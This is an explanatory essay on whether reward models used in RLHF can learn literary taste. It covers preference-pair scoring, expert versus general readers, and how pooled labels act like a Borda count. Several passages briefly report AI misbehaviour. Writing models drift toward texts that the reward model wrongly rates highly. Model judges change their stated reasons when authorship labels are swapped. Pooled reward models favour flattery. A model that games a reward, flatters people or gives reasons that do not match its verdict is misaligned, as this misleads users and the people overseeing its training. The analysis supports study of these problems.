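# Whether reward models can learn aesthetic taste, and what their failures say about learning human values

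## How a reward model learns preferences, and what learning taste would mean

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores a piece of text by how much people would prefer it to other texts written for the same purpose. Developers train it on records of human choices, then use its scores to train a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to write more of the kind of text people chose. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It is part of *post-training*, the stage that turns a raw model, which can only continue text, into an assistant. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method's roots to economics, philosophy and optimal control.

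A computer can check some kinds of work, such as by running a program's tests. Training relies on people's preferences when no such check exists, and poems and stories are perhaps the clearest example. People recognise good writing more easily than they can say what makes it good, and much the same seems true of kindness or fairness. A model that can learn to recognise good writing from examples might therefore learn to recognise kindness and fairness too, and if it fails with writing, it may fail with them for the same reasons.

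### From choices to scores

A reward model learns from *preference pairs*, each consisting of two responses to the same prompt and a label for the one somebody preferred. In *Lecture 8* of a course on post-training, Lambert uses the example of two replies from early 2025, by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, to a request for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One is in neat rhyming couplets, while the other is looser and jokes about the fish's three-second memory. Neither is wrong, and a rater picks the one they prefer.

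Raters compare texts mainly because comparing is easy. Someone who couldn't write the better of two poems can often still pick it out. *UniCreative*, a 2026 paper on training models to write, adds the statistical reason that comparing two answers to the same prompt removes the variation caused by some prompts being harder than others. Some developers let raters say how strongly they prefer a text, on a five-point scale with a tie option or an eight-point scale without one. According to Lambert, though, nearly everyone then reduces the rating to a winner and a loser before training.

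To turn winners and losers into scores, developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) for the score of text A. The Bradley-Terry model then gives the chance that a rater picks A over B as

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. When the two scores are equal, the predicted chance that A is chosen is 50%. When A scores one point higher, it is 73%, so the model predicts that A will win 73 of 100 choices between these texts. The formula does not distinguish whether the other 27 come from careless raters or from readers with different tastes. A lead of two points gives 88%, and three points 95%. Because the prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, adding ten to every score changes no prediction, and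 a score of 4 is meaningful only relative to the other text's score.

A typical reward model is a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number, the score. Training adjusts the model to raise the logarithm of the probability it gives to the rater's actual choice, averaged over all the pairs in the data. Suppose the model scores A one point above B, which gives A a probability of about 0.73. If the rater chose A, the penalty is −log(0.73), about 0.31. If the rater chose B, the penalty is −log(0.27), about 1.31, and the adjustment is larger. Over many thousands of pairs, features that tend to go with the chosen text come to raise the score, whether or not anyone had those features in mind.

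This procedure assumes that a preference can be reduced to a number. The usual justification is a 1947 theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which shows that people choose as if maximising a single quantity if their preferences obey a few axioms. For instance, they must be able to compare any two options, and if they prefer A to B and B to C, they must prefer A to C. Lambert argues that essentially none of the axioms hold for the preferences that RLHF collects. People's preferences shift while they are labelling, depend on how the question is framed and are sometimes circular. That seems right, but a number that roughly summarises preferences can still predict many choices, and we can measure how much it misses.

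### Training a writer against the score

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the language model to imitate good answers by making them more likely given their prompts. Someone has to supply these answers, and they contain no information about which of two decent answers is better.

Reinforcement learning adds that information. The language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely in future. Left alone, this process would drag the model towards whatever happens to score well, including gibberish that the reward model misjudges. So developers add a penalty for drifting from the starting point. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) sets out the standard objective: choose the model π that maximises

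average reward − τ × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the model before this stage of training. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the new model's probabilities for texts differ from the old model's, and τ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this difference. The objective has an exact solution, in which the new probability of a text is proportional to its old probability times e^(reward/τ).

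Changing τ can greatly change what the trained model writes, even with the same reward model. Suppose the starting model was equally likely to write two poems, and the reward model scores one a point higher. At τ = 1, the trained model is 2.7 times as likely to write the higher-scoring poem as the other, a split of 73 to 27, which happens to match the predicted split among raters. At τ = 0.1, it is about 22,000 times as likely to write the higher-scoring poem.

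Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, reaches the same target without a separate reward model. Rearranging the exact solution gives a reward for any language model. This reward is τ times the logarithm of an answer's new probability over its old one, plus a constant that is the same for every answer to the prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between rewards, so the constant cancels. The resulting expression depends on the language model's own probabilities, and developers can fit it directly to the preference pairs. The original form of DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs. In *online* DPO, the model keeps writing new pairs during training and a judge labels them. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) studies online DPO for creative writing, comparing judges that answer at once with judges that reason first.

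The judge can take several forms, and results for one often fail to hold for another.

- A *scalar reward model* outputs one number directly, with no written reasoning. Everything above describes this kind.
- A *generative reward model* writes out reasons and then gives a verdict. The one in *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) compares two continuations of a story by first writing an analysis of coherence, originality, emotional engagement and fit with the outline, and only then names the better one. The judge in *UniCreative* (2026) goes a step further and draws up fresh criteria for each request. Both kinds still learn from preference data.
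- A *model judge* is a general language model that somebody simply asks which text is better, with no special training for the task.
- A *rubric* is a written list of criteria, such as "the dialogue sounds like speech". It needs a reader to apply it, and in AI training that reader is usually a language model.

A judge that writes out its reasons is easier to inspect, but its verdict may not follow from those reasons, and its criteria may not be the ones readers use.

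### Three things called taste

People who ask whether a model has taste can mean different things. In *Why We Like Things*, an essay on the technology industry's fondness for the word, Nguyen complains that people who invoke taste often don't explain what it is. At least three senses of the word matter here.

The narrowest meaning of taste is one person's liking. *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* (Leder, Goller and colleagues, 2016) measured how much of taste is private. Ninety-five women rated 100 abstract paintings and 100 men's faces, then rated them again a week later so that steady personal liking could be separated from passing whims. The researchers split the variation in ratings into a shared part, which reflects how high or low everyone tends to rate a picture, and a private part, which depends on the particular pairing of viewer and picture. Among women told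 to follow their own taste, the private part made up about 75% of taste for the paintings and 40% for the faces. A second group was told to rate as other people would. This lowered the private share for the paintings only slightly, which suggests that the women had no firm idea of a common standard for judging them.

Those are abstract paintings, seen for five seconds by people who mostly knew little about art. Stories have plots and meanings that readers can agree about, so individual taste could well explain less of the variance for fiction. But *Consensus and contention in beauty judgment*, a research review, reports that individual taste usually explains at least half the variance in aesthetic judgments. A reward model trained on everyone's pooled choices, with no information about the reader, cannot predict that part.

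A reward model can at best predict *shared preference*, the part of people's choices that holds across a group. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) write a preference for a text as a sum of four terms: what a program can check, what a written criterion can capture, what is shared but neither can capture, and a remainder that combines noise and personal preference. The first three make up shared preference. Their data come from 317 million judgments of 2.8 million texts, which people had already made in the ordinary course of things. For fiction, these include upvotes on Reddit stories, book deals, magazine selections and awards. Each of these labels reflects the preference of a different group, so a model that has learned what Reddit users upvote has learned what that group prefers, and a prize jury may prefer something else.

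A prize jury uses taste in another sense, as a standard that trained judges defend. Nguyen finds this sense in Hannah Arendt's reading of Kant. Someone who calls a thing beautiful reports a pleasure and also asks other people to agree. No proof can force them to, so the judge can only "woo the consent of everyone else". Nguyen's example of how people acquire such a standard is the painter Josef Albers's teaching at Black Mountain College. Albers had students criticise one another's work before the teacher spoke, so that they learned to see more and to put what they saw into words. On this view a judge can be mistaken, and can realise it after hearing a good argument. An award records the jury's decision but not the arguments behind it, so a model might predict juries very well and still have learned only part of what the jurors know.

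### What would count as having learned it

The easiest way to test a reward model is to hold back some pairs during training and count how often it gives the higher score to the text people preferred. Spangher and colleagues divide their data by prompt or question, so that a model cannot do well by remembering prompts from training. Better stories also tend to have fewer grammatical errors, and raters may favour longer ones, so a model can appear to have taste when it is only detecting errors or measuring length. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) therefore uses a benchmark of 1,800 pairs in English and Chinese, matched as closely as possible on grammar, factual accuracy and length.

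Three statistics come up repeatedly in such work:

- *Kappa* measures how far raters agree beyond chance, so two readers who agree on 75% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%, have a kappa of 0.5.
- An *odds ratio* divides the odds of an outcome in one group by the odds in another, so if experts picked a story three times for every time they passed it over, and other readers picked it half the time, the odds ratio would be 3.
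- *AUC*, short for "area under the curve", is the chance that a score puts a randomly drawn preferred text above a randomly drawn rejected one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

A harder test is whether what the model learned carries over to new genres and new readers. A model trained only on fantasy may have learned what fantasy readers like, or something about good prose in general, and testing it on held-out pairs of fantasy texts won't show which. Similarly, predicting one group's choices well is little evidence that the model can predict another's.

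The most important test of a reward model for training is whether its score stays accurate when a writing model is trained to raise it. Accurately predicting choices between existing texts doesn't guarantee this, because training pushes the writing model toward the texts that score highest, and some of those will score high only because the reward model is wrong about them. Training also moves the writing model away from the sort of text that raters saw. For this reason Lambert calls a reward model's accuracy on a benchmark "a proxy for a proxy".

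This test requires a second judge that played no part in the training, ideally human readers. Because readers are slow and expensive, researchers often use a stand-in. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* uses a 32-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on votes for human-written Reddit stories. The paper notes that its main result holds relative to that model and does not establish better writing in general.

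### Value learning, and why stories are a useful case

*Value learning* means getting an AI system to acquire what people value from evidence such as their choices, examples and explanations, instead of having programmers write the values down. LessWrong's *value learning* page credits the proposal to Daniel Dewey's 2011 paper "Learning What to Value". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015) gives the motive, which is that a very capable machine will act as programmed, and the program may fit its makers' intentions poorly. Some later definitions require more than good predictions. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires an explicit account of what each value means in a given domain and how much weight each person gives it, and a single score supplies neither. People also care about far more than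 their actions ever show, so a system has to infer the rest from a small sample. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) calls this the value generalization problem, and argues that it is soluble because human values have a rational structure that lets one infer some of them from others.

Creative writing is a good test case for learning human values because it shares the difficulties of that larger problem but is easier to study. It has no answer key, and readers disagree about it, including some who have thought hard about their judgments. Researchers can draw on an enormous number of existing votes, prizes and rejections. They can also see a reward model's errors in the stories written to score well with it. If the model has learned to favour the wrong thing, anyone who reads a dozen of those stories in a row can notice, for example, that they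 all end the same way.

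## Whose taste the labels record: expert and general readers

If trained writers and other readers would label the same preference pairs differently, developers have to decide whose taste a reward model should learn. For literary prose, the two groups differ. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) showed both groups the same passages in an experiment whose hypotheses and analysis they had registered beforehand. Their 28 expert readers came from leading US Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing, such as the Iowa Writers' Workshop. Their 516 general readers were college-educated people from the US and UK without that training, recruited through Prolific, which supplies paid participants.

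### An experiment in imitation

The researchers asked people and models to imitate 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang, Annie Ernaux, Margaret Atwood, Junot Díaz and Ernest Hemingway. For each author, writers received 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and a detailed summary of a real passage. They then wrote their own version of that passage from the summary, in the author's voice and in up to 450 words. The experts wrote the human passages themselves, three experts for each author, at $75 a passage and with no time limit. Three models from 2024, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, got the same instructions. This produced 150 pairs of passages, one by a human and one by a model.

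Three experts and 19 general readers judged each pair without knowing who had written either passage. The experts never judged their own work. All the readers chose which passage was better written. Separately, they saw the real author's passage and chose which imitation came closer to its voice. They had to choose one passage each time and give reasons.

In a second round, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on the complete works of 30 of the authors, all living. They cut the books into passages of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o describe what happens in each. For each author, they then trained a separate copy of the model to write the passages from their descriptions. They kept the test passages out of the training data. Each of the 30 models wrote one passage, which the researchers paired with each of the three human versions, making 90 pairs.

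| Passages and question | Readers | Odds ratio for AI | Chose AI passage | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, quality | Expert | 0.13 | 27% | 0.41 |
| Prompted, quality | General | 1.82 | 57% | 0.08 |
| Prompted, style | Expert | 0.16 | 29% | 0.58 |
| Prompted, style | General | 1.06 | 51% | 0.10 |
| Fine-tuned, quality | Expert | 1.87 | 58% | 0.67 |
| Fine-tuned, quality | General | 5.42 | 70% | 0.12 |
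| Fine-tuned, style | Expert | 8.16 | 74% | 0.54 |
| Fine-tuned, style | General | 16.65 | 80% | 0.26 |

The odds ratios make readers' preferences look stronger than they were. Every pair contains one AI passage and one human passage, so the odds of choosing the AI passage divided by the odds of choosing the human one equal the square of the odds of choosing the AI passage. An odds ratio of 0.13 therefore means that experts chose the AI passage about 27% of the time. They preferred the human passage by a little under three to one, although Chakrabarty and colleagues describe this preference as six- to eight-fold.

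Even so, the two groups leaned in opposite directions on quality. If a developer trained a separate reward model on each group's labels, one model would reward the chatbots' prose and the other would not. A model trained on the pooled labels would mostly reflect the general readers' taste, because they supplied 19 of every 22 judgments.

The wording of the quality question may have widened the gap. The instructions asked readers to consider coherence, effectiveness and fluency ("natural and smooth writing"). Chatbot prose is usually smooth, so readers who took the instructions literally had a reason to choose it that trained writers might have discounted.

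### What fine-tuning changed

After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the machine's passages, general readers by a wider margin. The experts' reversal is more informative because it helps show what they had disliked in the machine's earlier passages.

Part of the answer is that the experts disliked prose that was recognisably a chatbot's. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, flagged 97% of the prompted passages and only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among the prompted passages, the more machine-like Pangram rated a passage, the less often experts chose it. General readers did not penalise such passages. To see whether clichés explained the link, the researchers had Claude 4.1 Opus list possible clichés in each passage, and two researchers kept only those they both accepted. The density of clichés accounted for 16.4% of the link between detectability and the experts' choices in the prompted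 passages. After fine-tuning it accounted for 1.3%, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Together, the three stylistic features the researchers tested accounted for about a quarter of the link in the prompted passages, leaving most of it unexplained.

The experts' agreement on quality also rose, from a kappa of 0.41 to 0.67, although they now split almost evenly between human and machine. To agree that much on a 58-to-42 split, they must have agreed pair by pair about which of the machine's passages were good, which they couldn't have done if their only skill was spotting chatbots. At least in this sample, then, experts objected to the assistants' default style rather than to all machine writing, and they had shared views about prose once that style was gone.

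This result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It is based on 30 machine-written passages, none longer than a page or two. The human writers had only 20 excerpts from which to imitate an author's voice, while the model had trained on everything the author had published. The study also used no reward model. The improvement came from training the model to imitate books, without using anyone's preferences about them.

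Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested later models in *Death of the Novel(ty)*. They had professional writers mark up five passages by GPT-5 and five by Claude 4.1, both prompted but not fine-tuned. The odds that the writers found a phrase creative were about half those for published human fiction. Ten passages is a very small sample, but the result suggests that experts still saw a gap between human fiction and the output of 2025 models. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a New York Times quiz from March 2026 in which general readers again showed a mild preference for machine prose. More than 86,000 readers compared passages blind, and 54% preferred the AI's.

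### How accurate a perfect model could be

Agreement among readers limits how well any reward model can predict them. Suppose that each pair has a group favourite, and that every reader picks it with the same probability q. Two readers agree if both pick the favourite or both miss it, so they agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

If choices are balanced overall, two people guessing would agree half the time. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most there could be:

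kappa = (q² + (1 − q)² − 1/2) / (1/2) = (2q − 1)²

Solving for q gives

q = (1 + √kappa) / 2

A perfect model of a group's taste would always pick the passage the group favours, so it would match a single reader with probability q. For judgments of quality in the prompted passages, q is 82% for experts and 64% for general readers. A reward model that predicts individual general readers with 64% accuracy might capture everything their preferences have in common, even though its accuracy is not far above the 50% expected by chance.

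The assumptions are wrong in several ways, and it helps to know in which direction each one pushes the answer.

Experts chose the human passage 73% of the time, so two of them would often agree even if they judged each pair only by its authorship. If the kappas count choices as human or AI, chance agreement was about 61%, and the expert ceiling is 87% by the same reasoning. The ceiling for general readers changes little, to 66%. A model that always picked the human passage would match experts 73% of the time, so a reward model trained on pairs like these could get most of the way to the expert ceiling by detecting AI text, without learning anything else about quality.

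Pairs also differ in difficulty, which lowers the ceiling on how often a perfect model could match a reader. In the extreme case, general readers all agree on 8% of the pairs and choose at random on the rest. Kappa is still 0.08, but a perfect model would match a reader only 54% of the time. The same extreme for experts gives about 70%. If choices are balanced, the ceiling is therefore between 54% and 64% for a general reader, and between 70% and 82% for an expert.

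Finally, readers aren't interchangeable, and a model that knows who is reading can beat the ceiling by predicting that person's own taste.

The ceiling also applies only to predicting one reader's choice, and a panel's majority is easier to predict. If q really is the same for every pair, the majority of 19 general readers picks the group's favourite about 90% of the time, roughly as often as the majority of three experts. Paying for more readers can therefore make up for low agreement, except on pairs where the group has no favourite.

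### Whether experts agree about the parts

Experts might agree more if they judged one aspect of a story at a time. *Art or Artifice?* (2023), an earlier paper that Chakrabarty led, provides data to test this. It introduced the Torrance Test of Creative Writing (TTCW), 14 yes-or-no questions about a story, such as whether it has both a surface meaning and a subtext. Ten experts, including writing professors and literary agents, applied the questions to 12 New Yorker stories and 36 stories that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 had written from the same plots. Three experts read each story.

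The New Yorker stories passed 85% of the tests, and the best model's stories passed 30%. Those models are long out of date, but the experts' level of agreement is still informative. Kappa averaged 0.41 over the 14 tests, the same as for overall quality in the imitation experiment. The tasks are too different for a close comparison, but the experts evidently still disagreed often when they judged separate criteria. They agreed more about subtext and originality of theme (kappa was 0.66 for each) than about whether the story was understandable and coherent (0.27).

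*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) collects published figures on how far people agree about hundreds of such criteria. It classes a kappa below 0.40 as low, which would cover eight of the 14 TTCW tests. Almost all the high figures come from trained coders using a fixed codebook. Three coders looking for parody in television scenes reached 0.82 on a similar scale, while three comedians judging the originality of 240 jokes reached 0.19. The comedians surely knew more about jokes than the coders did about parody, so high agreement seems to depend at least as much on shared instructions as on expertise.

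In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, 26 writers marked whether individual phrases were novel and whether they fitted their context. Saakyan and colleagues report kappas of 0.78 for novelty and 0.72 for fit, but the novelty figure is only slightly higher than random marking would give. They used a version of kappa that sets chance agreement at 50% however rare the marks are, because the usual version behaves badly when marks are rare. The writers marked only about 7% of phrases as novel. If they had marked that share at random, they would still have agreed on 87% of phrases, almost always by leaving them unmarked, and this version of kappa would have been 0.74. The 8,618 ratings included roughly 600 novelty marks, and 589 different phrases received at least one, so two writers can seldom have picked the same phrase. Experts who agree that a passage is good may be responding to quite different sentences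 in it.

The same paper indirectly compares experts with general readers. The researchers had GPT-5 count novel and ill-fitting phrases in pairs of passages, then tested whether the counts predicted people's choices. In 450 expert comparisons of human and AI imitations, passages with more novel phrases were more likely to win, with an odds ratio of 1.88 per standard deviation. In 450 comparisons by users of LMArena, a public website for comparing chatbots, the odds ratio was 1.24, at the edge of statistical significance. Ill-fitting phrases made a passage less likely to win among LMArena users but made no difference to the experts.

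GPT-5 was bad at finding the phrases that professional writers thought ill-fitting, so its count may reflect the crowd's idea of awkwardness more than the experts'. The two sets of passages also differed, since the crowd compared AI texts only with other AI texts. For both reasons, the results may not show that the crowd cares about sense and experts about novelty.

Experts sometimes disagree with themselves too. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) studied nine language-technology researchers and IT professionals who scored business proposals, a subjective task but very different from judging fiction. When experts scored some proposals again three months later, 37.5% of the scores were the same and the rest had moved by one point. The exact figure deserves little weight, because the reported percentages are all multiples of one eighth, which is consistent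 with a very small sample. If the same is true of fiction, some of the disagreement between experts comes from each expert's own inconsistency, which a model could not predict even with full information about the expert.

Lin and colleagues also tried to teach Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, to reproduce each expert's scores. Before fine-tuning, it matched one expert's exact score 34% of the time and another's only 2%. After fine-tuning on a few of each expert's scores, it matched them between 22% and 46% of the time, depending on the expert. A larger model might do much better, but the spread suggests that there is no single "expert judgment" to learn, and that some experts judge much more like a language model than others do.

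### Believing that a person wrote it

The readers in the imitation experiment didn't know which passages came from a machine. Many other labels, such as prizes and reviews, come from people who know the author's name or assume a person wrote the work. Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, measured how much that belief matters. They took 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one trivial incident on a bus in 99 styles, and had GPT-4 write a version of each. Then 556 people chose which version better matched the named style.

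People chose GPT-4's version 55.3% of the time without labels and 47.8% of the time with correct labels. When the labels were swapped, so that GPT-4's version appeared under Queneau's name, they chose it 61.5% of the time, 13.7 percentage points more than with correct labels.

Thirteen language models, tested in the spring of 2025, showed the same bias about two and a half times as strongly. They chose GPT-4's version 49.4% of the time without labels, 29.8% with correct labels and 64.1% with swapped labels. The bias persisted when the label read "written by an award-winning AI". For the exercise in Cockney dialect, the models chose GPT-4's version in 9 of 39 trials with correct labels and in 35 of 39 with swapped ones. The reasons they gave also changed with the labels. Models praised the human version's phonetic spelling when it was labeled correctly, but Claude Sonnet 4 called the same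 text "nearly incomprehensible" when it was labeled as AI writing.

In a larger experiment with 14 models as both writers and judges, Haverals and Martin compared each model's explanations for the same texts under opposite authorship labels. When both explanations discussed whether the texts followed the rules of the exercise, they favored different texts on that point in 30% of cases, compared with 9% for clarity. A developer who uses a model judge to label stories should hide who wrote them, and shouldn't take a sensible explanation as proof that the authorship label had no effect.

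This bias may partly explain the experts' verdict in the imitation experiment. Nobody told them which passages were AI-written, but chatbot prose was recognisable enough that they may have guessed and judged it more harshly. The bias is unlikely to explain the whole result, because correct labels made people choose GPT-4's text only 7.5 points less often, while the experts chose the AI passages 23 points less often than an even split. Trained writers may well have a stronger bias than the people Haverals and Martin tested, though, since AI threatens their living. Asking the experts to guess the author of each passage would have helped to separate this bias from their judgement of the writing.

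### Sharper perception or a shared school

Experts might differ from general readers because they perceive more in a text. They might also differ because they learned the same conventions in similar writing programmes. If experts perceive more, their labels are better data, and a developer should pay for them. But if the difference comes from shared training, the labels record the taste of one small group, which a reward model would then impose on everyone else.

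The results on style support the first view. Readers judged whether a passage sounded like, say, Junot Díaz, with Díaz's own passage in front of them. That question comes much closer to having a right answer than the question about quality does. Experts agreed with one another fairly well (a kappa of 0.58) and mostly chose the human imitation, while general readers hardly agreed at all and split evenly. Workshop conventions don't easily explain that difference. Experts also sometimes gave the same reasons. For example, two of the three judging one pair objected to the same metaphor about uncooked spaghetti. But general readers could perceive style too. When fine-tuning made the likeness stronger, 80% of their choices went to the imitation that most experts judged closer, and their kappa rose to 0.26.

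On quality, the second view is harder to dismiss. The experts all lived in the US, came from similar programmes, and had written the human passages. So they were judging work by people with the same training, who had presumably learned to avoid the same faults. Their high agreement doesn't settle the matter, because people who learn the same rules will agree whether or not the rules are any good, as the television coders show. A fair test would include experts from elsewhere, such as romance editors or critics from another literary tradition. If these outside experts sided with the MFA writers, shared schooling would be a much weaker explanation.

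Both views are probably partly right, and exposure may explain why. A phrase becomes a cliché through overuse. Someone who has read hundreds of stories notices repetition that nobody could notice in a single passage, and a reader who enjoys a simile that is new to them isn't making a mistake. But a chatbot with millions of users will keep using that simile, and general readers may tire of it too. If so, expert labels would partly predict what general readers will think later, which is a good reason to collect them even for a model meant to please the general public. Researchers could test this by giving general readers several dozen passages by the same model and seeing whether their choices move towards the experts'.

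### A defence of the crowd

Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* disputes the idea that crowds have poor taste, which people often assume when they blame bland or flattering AI on ordinary users' ratings. It uses data from 23,707 people in the UK and US who talked to pairs of anonymous chatbots and said which they preferred. The data run to June 2026 and cover 51 models, including recent ones such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Prolific sells rater data to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in showing that its raters have good judgment.

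Prolific used a language model to score each answer for how well it achieved the user's goal, how long it was and how much it flattered the user. It then counted how often the more effective answer won without being longer or more flattering, and how often a less effective answer won while being longer or more flattering. The first outcome was 2.49 times as common as the second. Longer answers did slightly worse than shorter ones.

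In the pooled data, an answer one standard deviation more flattering than its rival had 1.33 times the odds of winning. Prolific attributes about 60% of that effect to differences between the models that wrote the answers, rather than to flattery in individual answers. When Prolific held model strength fixed, the odds ratio was 1.12 for flattery and 1.28 for substance. It concludes that the crowd is a better judge than its reputation suggests, but that a reward model trained on the crowd's pooled votes would learn to favor flattery more than people actually do.

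Prolific also found that it could correctly predict a person's choice between two answers at most about 66% of the time. A model judge that read both answers improved on this by only about one percentage point, even when it also saw the person's past reasons. Age, country, education and ethnicity explained about 1% of the differences in how people judged. The 66% figure is close to the ceiling for general readers of literary prose, but this may be a coincidence. Each participant had their own conversations, so the data can't show how often two people would agree about the same pair of answers. Prolific says it hasn't yet run the repeat test that would distinguish inconsistency in people's choices from preferences its methods missed.

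These results are a fair answer to the claim that crowds have bad taste in general, but they tell us much less about fiction. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a tax form can tell whether they got it, and can discount the padding. A story has no such goal, and much of what Prolific would count as surface, such as tone and rhythm, is part of what makes it good. The general readers in the imitation experiment also came from Prolific, and their labels point to disagreement rather than bad taste. Their kappa was 0.08, so they had very little shared taste for a reward model to learn.

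## What a single score does with disagreement

A reward model gives every story a single score, however little readers agree about it. When readers want different things, the score depends on how training combines their labels.

### How three tastes become one ranking

Developers usually pool the preference pairs from all their raters. Even if they recorded who made each choice, the reward model normally doesn't receive that information. So if two people with opposite tastes label the same pair, the model gets the same data as if one person had been unable to decide.

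Suppose three equally large groups of readers compare an experimental story, a thriller and a family drama, and each group judges every pair equally often.

| Readers | Drama over experiment | Drama over thriller | Thriller over experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary readers | 40% | 90% | 7% |
| Thriller fans | 90% | 40% | 93% |
| Casual readers | 80% | 40% | 86% |
| All labels pooled | 70% | 57% | 62% |

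Literary readers like the experimental story best, and the other two groups like the thriller best. No group likes the drama best, but a reward model fitted to the pooled labels with the Bradley-Terry formula ranks it first, with a reward of 0.82, compared with 0.52 for the thriller and 0 for the experimental story. The fit is good, since these rewards reproduce the pooled percentages to within about one point.

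The drama wins because every group likes it nearly as much as its favourite and much more than its least favourite. With three stories, a distant second place wouldn't have been enough. If each group always chose according to a fixed ranking, a story that every group ranked second would win exactly half its comparisons. That is the average for all three stories, so it could at best tie. With four stories, it can win outright. If three groups each love a different story and all rank the fourth second, the fourth wins two thirds of its comparisons, and the other three can win as few as 44% each, however strongly each group prefers its favourite.

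Training a language model against the pooled reward then exaggerates the result. If the model starts out equally likely to write each of the three stories, then after training with the standard objective at τ = 0.1 it will write the drama 95% of the time and the thriller 5%. It will write the experimental story about once in 3,600 attempts, although a third of the readers like that one best.

### Two kinds of even split

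Imagine that half the readers choose story A over story B. They might be two camps, one that loves A and can't stand B, and one that feels the reverse. Or all of them might find the stories equally good and pick at random. Write d for the difference between the two rewards. In both cases the average penalty during training is

−½ log sigmoid(d) − ½ log sigmoid(−d)

The loss is smallest when the two stories get the same score (d = 0), so the model learns from both groups that the stories are equally good. That is true for the indifferent readers, and it doesn't matter which story they get. In the divided population, a system with information about each reader's preference could give everyone a story they love, while one that treats the stories as interchangeable gives half of them a story they can't stand.

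A developer can't distinguish opposing camps from indifferent readers with only one anonymous label per reader. The developer could separate them by asking the same people twice and recording who gave each answer. Readers in the camps would repeat their choices, while indifferent readers would change about half of theirs.

### A voting rule inside the reward model

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what pooling does in general. They use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity, mood or instructions. They proved that Bradley-Terry training with hidden context ranks texts by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by how often voters prefer it to the others.

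In a Borda election, voters rank the candidates, and a candidate earns a point for every rival a voter places below it. The equivalent for a reward model is a text's average chance of being chosen over the other texts. The reason is fairly simple. At the best fit, the wins that the model predicts for each text must add up to the wins it actually had:

sum over b of sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)) = sum over b of P(a preferred to b)

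The left side increases with r(a), so a text with a higher average win rate must have a higher reward. The proof assumes unlimited data, a model flexible enough to give any text any score, and pairs drawn at random from all the texts. Real training meets none of these conditions exactly, so real reward models tend to follow Borda count rather than match it exactly.

With a single score, the ranking of two stories can depend on a third. Suppose that 60 of 100 readers rank a ghost story first, a sea story second and a satire last, while the other 40 rank the sea story first, the satire second and the ghost story last. The ghost story beats the sea story 60 to 40. But everyone prefers the sea story to the satire, so the sea story has an average win rate of 70%, compared with 60% for the ghost story, and gets the higher reward. If the developer removes the satire from the data, the ghost story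 gets the higher reward, although no reader has changed their mind. So a developer's choice of which texts to include in the comparisons can determine which group's taste the reward model favors.

Raters can exploit this by lying about their preferences. If the 60 admirers of the ghost story claim to like the satire better than the sea story, the sea story's win rate drops to 40% and the ghost story comes first. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters therefore have an incentive to misreport what they like. Paid raters probably don't care enough to do this, but a devoted fan community voting on a public website might.

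Borda count also doesn't account for how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth 10 points to the 20% who need it and −1 point to everyone else, who find it annoying. On average it is worth 1.2 points per student, but it loses 80% of its comparisons, so the reward model learns to score answers higher without it. Fiction has similar cases, such as a book that a few readers treasure for life and most find slightly dull.

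Switching to another formula wouldn't solve this. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no fixed method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Ratings on a scale contain some information about strength of feeling, and fitting scores to them by least squares recovers the average. But this assumes one reader's 5 means the same as another's. It also gives more influence to people with extreme views, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous.

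### What real reward models do with disputed pairs

In theory, then, a reward model should give equal scores to two texts that split readers evenly. But it has to score texts it has never seen, and it may fail to predict which ones will divide readers. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2024) tested this on two collections of chatbot answers in which several people had judged each pair. Raters clearly disagreed about 39% of the pairs in one collection and 24% in the other.

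Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model based on Llama 3 8B on combined ratings from 1 to 5. When raters agreed, the model scored the two answers 1.57 points apart on average. The gap was 1.34 when raters strongly preferred opposite answers, and 0.86 when most raters called a tie. The model therefore scored divided pairs much more like agreed ones than like ties. Training on every individual label made the gaps smaller, but according to Zhang and colleagues, the model still scored divided pairs much like agreed ones.

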